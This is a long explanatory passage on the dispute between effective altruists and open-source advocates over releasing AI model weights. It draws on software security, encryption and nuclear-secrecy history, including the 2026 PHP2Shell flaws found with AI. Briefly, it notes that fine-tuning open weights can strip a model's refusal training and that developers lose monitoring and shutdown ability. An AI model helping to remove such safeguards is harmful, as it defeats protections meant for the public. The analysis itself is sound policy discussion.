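# Effective Altruism, AI Safety and the Open-Source AI Movement: The Dispute over Openness and Control

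## The two communities and what "open" means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The open-source AI movement wants people to be free to run, study, change and share the AI systems they use. The two movements disagree about whether developers of powerful AI models should let anyone download them. Many effective altruists fear that people will use downloaded models to do great harm, and that developers can't withdraw a model once people have copies. Many open-source advocates fear that if the models aren't released, a few companies and governments will keep them on their own servers and decide who may use them and for what.

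### Effective altruism and its route to AI

Effective altruism took shape among scholars at Oxford University. According to the movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply its ideas. They start from the observation that some charities help a hundred or even a thousand times as many people as others for the same money. Insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments of rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life. Effective altruists also try to be impartial, counting the interests of strangers abroad, animals and people not yet born, and they look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. They consider pandemics one such problem. COVID-19 killed over 21 million people, while terrorism killed about 500,000 in fifty years, yet the United States has spent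 around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism and spends around $8 billion on preventing pandemics.

Effective altruists usually deal with uncertainty by calculating expected value, multiplying the good an outcome would do by the probability that their action brings it about. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a disaster that would kill a billion people therefore counts as saving a million lives. Existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, rank very high by this method. They rank even higher for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The method's weakness is that the probabilities are often guesses, and if the project's chance of success were one in a million, it would count as saving only a thousand lives.

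Effective altruists added AI to the list by the same reasoning. If machines match people at all tasks, technological progress could speed up dramatically, and people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The problem also looked neglected. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that a few thousand researchers work on making AI follow human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making it more powerful. The same page also warns of a second bad outcome, "an extreme concentration of power in the hands of a tiny elite". Open-source advocates have the same worry, so effective altruists cannot settle the argument over downloadable models by appealing to their movement's premises alone.

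### Free software, open source and the right to fork

The open-source side has older roots. Richard Stallman, a programmer, has campaigned since 1983 for what he calls free software, "free" as in liberty. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change its source code (the human-readable text that programmers write), to pass on exact copies, and to pass on modified ones. Without them, he argues, the developer holds "power that no one should have" over the users. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues more from results, saying that everyone has benefited from removing the barriers to using, sharing and improving software. Stallman finds talk of "advantages" too weak when freedom is at stake.

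In practice, the freedoms include a right to fork a program, which means taking its code and starting an independent version. When Oracle acquired the MySQL database by buying Sun Microsystems, MySQL's original developer continued the code under the name MariaDB. In 2010, contributors to the OpenOffice suite forked it as LibreOffice. The people who run an open project therefore keep authority over it only as long as enough contributors stay.

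Stallman extends his distrust of gatekeepers to online services, where the user's computing is done on a server that the operator controls. Most people use AI this way, through a chatbot on a company's machines. But he also thinks that a developer who writes a program and keeps it private mistreats nobody. By these standards, a laboratory would do nothing wrong by keeping a dangerous model private, but would do wrong by renting it out as a service.

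### Weights and the degrees of release

Programmers create an AI model by running a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful outputs. They do not write its behaviour line by line. Elizabeth Seger of the London think tank Demos, speaking on a Carnegie Council podcast, compared weights to an MP3 file, which looks like a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into music. The equivalent of the player is the much smaller program that runs the model.

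The weights matter because they hold the result of a model's expensive initial training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) with little data and computing power.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, sets out seven levels of access. The table follows this scheme and adds OLMo as an example of the last level.

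| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning interface | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
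| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also inspect how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of the above, for any purpose | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

People usually call the first four levels "closed". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary just after them. Before that boundary, a developer can still update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the model down, but loses all of these options once the public has the weights.

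Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", which blurs the distinctions between levels of openness. The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the term's meaning in 2024. Under its definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay private where the developer cannot lawfully share it, as with medical records. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

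Some critics thought the definition too loose and others thought it too strict, as a January presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, shows. The Free Software Foundation, Stallman's organisation, would call an application nonfree if its training data stayed private, though it grants that using one could be "ethically excusable". Others thought the definition too strict because none of the top commercial releases qualified, and because developers had already made thousands of new versions of Llama without seeing its training code.

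The definition also leaves out safety; the Open Source Initiative treats responsible development and regulation as a separate discussion. The definition requires that users be free to use a model for any purpose, so a model whose licence forbade weapons work would not qualify. BLOOM's makers published its weights, data and code but restricted some uses. With different legal terms, it would probably have qualified.

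The charge of "openwashing" grew out of the same confusion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), drawing on work by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, describes it as promoting a model's openness for reputational or legal benefit without supplying what would make it open source. The European Union's AI Act offers such a legal benefit because it partly exempts open models from its obligations. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that source code once gave people the complete blueprint, while open weights provide "only the finished artifact". With the weights alone, outsiders cannot properly check a developer's safety claims. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds that firms building on such models may end up dependent on the companies that trained them.

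Strict open-source advocates criticize Meta for withholding parts of Llama, while people worried about misuse object to what it did publish. Seger argues that most of the harms require only the weights, while many of the benefits also require the training code and documentation. Weights alone are still enough for a good deal of research on how models work and how they fail.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

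*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identified five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Later writers, including Zhang, have adopted the list.

Access to model weights widens over time, and attempts to limit it tend to fail. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but the weights were circulating freely within days. Some people still lack the skill or hardware to use open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too large to run on a laptop.

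Users can also customise the model far more deeply than a company's service would allow. They can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and they no longer have to accept one company's view of what it may talk about. But fine-tuning can just as easily remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Closed models have a milder form of this problem when their developers sell fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

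A third change is that users can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank can use it on confidential records without sending them to anyone else.

The remaining two properties are losses of control. First, the developer cannot recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a copy down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy or keep a private one. A company can also fix a closed model for everyone at once, but it cannot make anyone install a new version of an open one. Second, the developer cannot see what people do with the model. Some monitoring is possible when customers rent it from a specialised hosting company, which knows what it is running. There is none on a private computer, which gives hospitals privacy but also gives criminals secrecy.

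Licences do little to restore control. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's terms prohibited.

### Effective altruists, the safety community and Anthropic

Commentators often treat effective altruism, AI safety and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as a single group. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that many of its newly rich employees were "out-and-out effective altruists", were "hiding in plain sight", or were at least curious about the movement.

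Effective altruism and AI safety overlap. Effective altruists helped start safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and EA donors fund a good deal of safety research. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) announced the same move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, to work on Claude's character.

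Still, the three are different. Effective altruism also covers malaria and factory farming, and many of its followers have nothing to do with AI. The AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work to prevent serious harm from AI, extends well beyond EA. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds longtermist philosophy behind much, but not all, of the field. It also records the objection that this philosophy draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. The *International AI Safety Report* had advisers from over 30 countries, and its reviewers included Hugging Face, Meta and the Mozilla Foundation, none of which is hostile to openness.

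Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes the company's charter as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But Anthropic is also a business that sells access to closed models, and it would lose customers to a free model that did the same work. An effective altruist outside the company may share its opinion of open weights without having that commercial interest. Daniela Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

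The open-source camp also includes groups with different motives. Meta and DeepSeek have published weights for their own reasons, and neither speaks for the volunteers and nonprofits who wanted openness before they did.

Some people work in both communities. Stella Biderman belongs to EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. She co-wrote the paper on the five properties and reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani led that paper, which makes a case for the benefits of open models, and helped write the report. So did Seger, who has warned about misuse of open models and says she also worries about corporate control.

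### Three questions in dispute

Seger thinks the debate over how open a given model should be suffers from three false assumptions: that a model must be fully open or fully closed, that every model needs the same treatment, and that the decision must be permanent. A developer can keep a model closed at first and open it later, but cannot close it again once it is open.

The dispute is partly about who should hold the capability. Keeping models closed leaves it with a few companies, which alone decide what the models may do. Publishing them gives it to everyone with the means to run them, including malicious people. The best argument Seger has heard for corporate control is that a government can find and regulate three or four companies more easily than a crowd, but she is not sure she believes it.

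In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published an equivalent model after minimal testing. A careful developer's restraint then achieves little unless its rivals hold back too, or somebody has the authority to stop them.

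## What open software showed about transparency and security

Both sides in the dispute over model weights cite the history of software. Open-source advocates point out that programmers have published their code for decades, that much of the internet runs on it, and that the United States once tried to restrict encryption programs as weapons and gave up. People worried about misuse reply that security researchers who discover a dangerous flaw usually keep it secret until the maintainers have a fix.

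Publication worked better when a fix existed, the people at risk could install it, and attackers gained little from the information.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the many-eyes claim

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an essay on military ciphers. He wanted a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, so that only a short key had to remain secret. An army can change a key much faster than it can design a new system. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. When the US government wanted a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, it published the candidates and invited researchers around the world to attack them before it picked one in 2000.

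Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows how a system works. They don't have to publish everything, and the system is secure only if some secret, such as a key, remains. For AI, the principle is a good argument for companies to explain how their safeguards work, since a filter that fails once attackers understand it is a weak filter. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer holds no key that would prevent this.

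The programmer Eric Raymond made a bolder claim for openness in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued that if enough people read and test the code, somebody will soon understand any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

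Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source library OpenSSL, is a difficult case for Raymond's argument. A large share of websites used OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. It let one computer send another a short message, state the message's length, and ask for it back, but it never checked the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and the site's private keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014.

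The faulty lines in OpenSSL were public for two years, but almost nobody had the job of reading them. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw while auditing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it independently with an automated testing tool that would also have worked on a closed program.

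Fixing the flaw went much better than finding it. OpenSSL published a fix on the day it announced the flaw. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted sites had been vulnerable. In the traffic records they examined, they found no sign of attacks before the announcement, though attackers began scanning within a day of it. Almost two months later, about 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. When the researchers wrote to the operators of vulnerable machines, patching rose by nearly half, so some of the delay came from operators who hadn't heard about the flaw.

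The flaw in xz was deliberate. Most Linux systems include xz, a tool for compressing files, and one tired volunteer maintained it. From 2021 an account named Jia Tan contributed useful work while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a particular key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it about five weeks later. He had noticed that logins to his test machine took half a second too long and traced the delay to xz.

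Freund had no connection with the xz project and needed nobody's permission to investigate, which is evidence in favor of openness. But he didn't find the backdoor by reading the public code. The attacker had disguised the malicious part as test data, and the script that activated it was in the download package but not in the public repository. Openness had also helped the attacker, because a stranger could earn control of the project by doing unpaid work for it. The backdoor had reached mostly test editions of Linux, whose makers withdrew it within days. If it had been discovered a few months later, it might already have been on servers around the world.

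*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) offers more systematic evidence than famous cases like Heartbleed and xz. It covers seven and a half years of security flaws in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers audit their code unusually carefully. The rate at which people reported flaws in the oldest code fell over time, as Raymond would expect, but it fell slowly. Flaws already present when the study began had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. On this evidence, open code gets safer if competent people keep examining it, but fewer people do so, and they find flaws more slowly, than Raymond's slogan suggests.

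Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read the line of code that caused Heartbleed, but outsiders can still find faults in an open-weight model by testing it. If a fault hurts the model's own users, such as a tendency to write insecure programs, the software pattern mostly holds. The developer can publish a better version, and users have a reason to switch, just as website owners wanted the Heartbleed patch because the flaw endangered their sites. The pattern breaks down with misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded a model wants to keep the version that helps with crime.

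### The encryption fights of the 1990s

Until the 1990s, mainly governments and banks used strong encryption. US export rules classed encryption software as a munition, and anyone who sent it abroad needed a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The rules treated printed books more leniently than disks, so MIT Press published the source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

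In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in which telephones would use the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to get around this. Each chip sent a data field that identified the key investigators needed, but the field was protected by a checksum of only 16 bits. By trying tens of thousands of values, a user could find a fake field that the receiving chip accepted, and then make encrypted calls without giving the government access. Few people wanted a phone with a government-held key anyway, and the chip failed commercially. The flaw also supported Kerckhoffs's argument, since the agency had kept the design from outside experts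 who might have caught the mistake earlier.

When Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley, the State Department told him that he would need a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which advocates of open models often leave out. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so *Bernstein v. United States* left no binding precedent on appeal. Another appeals court did decide in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment covers source code. The judges in both cases reasoned that programmers read code and use it to explain ideas to each other. It isn't clear that this argument extends to model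 weights, since nobody reads them.

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told the Senate in 1997 that strong encryption without a back door for police would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". For many years, the federal courts' annual wiretap reports did not support his prediction. The report for 2000 listed 22 wiretaps in which investigators met encryption, and it did not keep them from the content in any of those cases. The first four failures appeared in the report for 2012. These numbers probably understate the problem, because investigators may not request a wiretap that they expect to be useless. Ransomware gangs also use published ciphers to lock their victims' files. Still, strong encryption made online banking and shopping possible, and the disaster Freeh predicted did not happen.

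The controls made Americans less safe even after they ended. To sell their products abroad, American companies had built in deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and much of that code stayed in use. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had abandoned the restriction, researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced modern browsers and servers to fall back on the weak encryption.

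Open-source advocates have good reason to cite this history. Officials treated encryption, a general-purpose tool, as a weapon and asked the public to trust a system that gave the state privileged access. They predicted catastrophe if they lost, but the public was better off when they did. The controls also did little to keep encryption from foreigners. A George Washington University survey counted 805 foreign products with encryption, from 35 countries, by 1999. Another American program therefore added little risk, or what people discussing AI now call marginal risk. The same argument applies to model weights where developers in other countries already publish equivalent models.

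Encryption differs from AI in two ways that weaken the comparison. It mostly protects its user and seldom gives them power to attack others, so the offence-defence balance favoured release from the start, whereas a general AI model can help both attackers and defenders. Controls on encryption were also unusually hard to enforce, because a single graduate student could write the software. Few companies can afford to develop a leading AI model, so a government could monitor them all, at least until one of them published its weights.

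### When researchers should publish a flaw

Security researchers have also argued about openness, and their dispute is closer to the question of what to release and when. In the early 1990s many software companies ignored private reports of flaws in their products, so some researchers adopted full disclosure. They published every detail at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. This embarrassed the companies into action and let administrators defend themselves, but attackers could read the list too. In 2001, after a series of destructive worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

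The two sides gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a deadline, and publishes when the fix is ready or the time runs out. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports, set a deadline of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, adopted 90 days in 2014.

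The pressure of public disclosure does seem to make companies fix flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, found that the chance of a company releasing a patch at any given moment rose almost two and a half times once a flaw became public. Open-source projects also patched faster than closed ones. Similarly, companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline.

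Publishing a flaw can also put users at risk. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012) used records from 11 million computers to find attacks that had begun before the flaws became public. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not kept the users safe. But after disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. A patch can also reveal a flaw, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. In an earlier study that used decoy computers, Arora and two colleagues found that attacks spiked when a company patched a flaw that nobody had known about.

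These results support a period of secrecy if the maintainers use it to prepare a fix and users then install it quickly. The value of secrecy also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, and estimates of how often that happens vary. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of flaws and estimated a chance of about 6% that outsiders would discover a given flaw within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) studied flaws in browsers and phones and estimated the chance at 15% to 20%. Both estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching.

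### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs up to 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both. In the first, if a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. This allowed an attacker to corrupt the server's memory and run their own code, and on a common setup they needed no password. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request.

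The code had always been public, and people had come close to the problem several times. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that built the attack, traces the history back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw in the memory limit and thought his attack too dangerous to publish. In 2020 a user reported that long variables could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report got little attention. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside audit in years. A tight budget limited its scope, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). A developer fixing one of Quarkslab's findings then saw the first signs of the memory flaw.

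That was two years before the emergency. The maintainers worked out several possible fixes, but each would have broken existing software or created new problems, and the security team needed consensus to choose one. Nobody had shown that an attacker could take over a server this way, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Raymond assumed that once somebody understood a bug, the fix would be obvious to someone, but here a few people understood part of the bug and couldn't agree on the fix.

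AI changed the maintainers' priorities by proving the danger. OpenAI had invited Calif into its Patch the Planet programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) says the programme gives open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Calif began its audit on 30 July and, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, used GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected little, because others had already checked PHP with AI, including a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But human knowledge of PHP's history evidently still mattered. Calif's researchers asked questions based on Esser's old discovery, and within days they had the start of a working attack.

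Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. Several teams with strong models had found the same flaw in the same program within two weeks. The older estimates of 6% or 20% a year look much too low for such conditions, and attackers with comparable models could presumably do the same.

Secrecy held for about ten weeks while the maintainers wrote the fix and large hosting companies prepared, but it failed in the last two days. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It also accuses Chainguard, a company that had received the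 patch in advance, of publishing software that contained the fix before everyone else could get it, which gave attackers something to study. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, a forum user later said they had broken the embargo without knowing it existed. Organisations took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

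Attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell days before patches were available. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws themselves, a longer embargo would have given them more time to attack.

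The feared wave of break-ins did not arrive in October. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, by the 26th one laboratory's decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher had watched attackers take control of decoys that he had set up to be easy targets. There was still no known public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, and a security company had withdrawn its claim of one. Later accounts conflict. On 4 November the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers, while on 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker credits the embargo, which largely held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

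A fix existed, but many of the people at risk could not easily install it. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on old versions that the project no longer repairs. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems may never get the patch. In November, after the first fix, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had opened the same route to attackers.

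Both sides can cite the PHP case. Outsiders could audit PHP without a company's permission because its code was open. But the defenders got their head start from a closed model that OpenAI gave selected researchers access to. If the weights of an equally capable model had been public in July, attackers could have run the same search with no duty to report what they found. Defenders would have had the model too, including many OpenAI had not invited, but they would still have needed people to handle the results. Since July the PHP team has worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and Whittaker describes the foundation as starved of money.

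The closed route also gives a few organisations a good deal of power over everyone else's security. OpenAI decides who may use its strongest security models. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI drew up after the PHP case, under which the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first. Large hosts and distributors got the PHP patch early, while owners of small websites had to wait for the public release, when attackers got it too.

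Published weights cannot be recalled, but this matters less than it first appears for a model that finds software flaws, because the flaws can be fixed in the affected software, such as PHP. Proposals to delay the release of weights rely on this reasoning. If defenders use a model first and fix what it finds, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit when it is published. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe have warned that many other harms from AI have no comparable patch. Even in software, the delay helps only those who update. A PHP server that its owner never patches will be as exposed after a six-month delay as on the first day.

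## What open science showed about dangerous knowledge

Developers can usually patch a software flaw once someone reports it, but scientists have sometimes discovered dangers that nobody could fix. Since the 1930s, they have argued over whether to publish such discoveries. Restraint worked when only a few laboratories could do the research and nearly all of them agreed to it before the important results came out. It mostly failed when the argument began after a manuscript was finished.

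### The norm of sharing and the Bermuda Principles

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the unwritten rules of science. One of them was that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community, so scientists earn credit for a finding by sharing it. Sharing also lets others check the result. But scientists compete to be first, and they normally keep their data to themselves until they publish a paper.

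The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, went much further. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to release raw data on the internet immediately, to claim no right to use it first, and not to seek patents. Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories were to post new sequences every day, whereas an earlier American rule had allowed them six months.

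In *The Bermuda Triangle*, Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) trace the Human Genome Project's daily release of data to biologists who studied a tiny worm and had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. The project's leaders also feared that gene patents would slow research. The historian Hallam Stevens sees the influence of the free software movement too. Some participants worried about careless data and about losing credit for their work, and Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own policies. They accepted daily release because two funders, the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so this famous case of scientific openness depended on a good deal of central control.

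The Human Genome Project published a draft of the human genome sequence in 2001, and anyone could use it. The project's leaders hardly had to consider misuse, because the sequence was of little use to an attacker.

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Two years later he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), his British colleagues thought the reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

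In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists and physicists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the reaction might spread through a mass of uranium and explode. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

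The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to hold their papers. Szilard and his friends then put together a pact under which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. On 31 March one of Szilard's friends cabled Paris.

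Joliot refused. His last cable read, "my opinion is to publish now". He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he thought nuclear power stations would come much sooner than bombs. To get money for that research, his team needed to be first. As far as he knew, two refugees had proposed the pact, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it or that the manuscripts would stay out of German and Soviet hands. A mistaken news report had also given the French the impression that Americans had already published their result. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, mentions only an American letter that had already appeared in print.

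On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. A physicist in Britain warned his government, three scientists in Germany wrote to theirs, and both countries began official research. Joliot was right that German scientists already knew about fission, since Germans had helped discover it, but his paper helped them get their government's attention.

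Szilard had more success in 1940, after the war began. He withheld a paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded several colleagues to withhold papers too. The most valuable secret was probably Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold it, but a senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough of the rare alternative. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German project might still have failed for other reasons.

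The secrecy still had gaps. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with bombs. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send every American paper on fission to a committee before printing it. The committee expected to publish the papers later with their original dates, so authors would lose no credit. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

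The war made Breit's task easier than Szilard's had been a year earlier. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission after the war began, so the Americans no longer had to fear that Joliot would print the same results first. With France falling to the German army, few American physicists still needed persuading. Physicists needed more than the basic idea to build a bomb, so it was still worth hiding the measurements they needed. Szilard's critics had said in 1939 that secrecy came too late because the basic idea was already public.

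### Asilomar, 1975

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as experience eased the early fears.

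In *One Study, Two Paths*, Holtcamp (2012) calls Asilomar a widely praised model of scientific self-regulation. But the scientists there were trying to prevent accidents, and they restricted experiments without keeping any findings secret. Unlike a pause in experiments, the publication of a dangerous result can't be undone.

### The bird flu papers, 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Both teams had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans.

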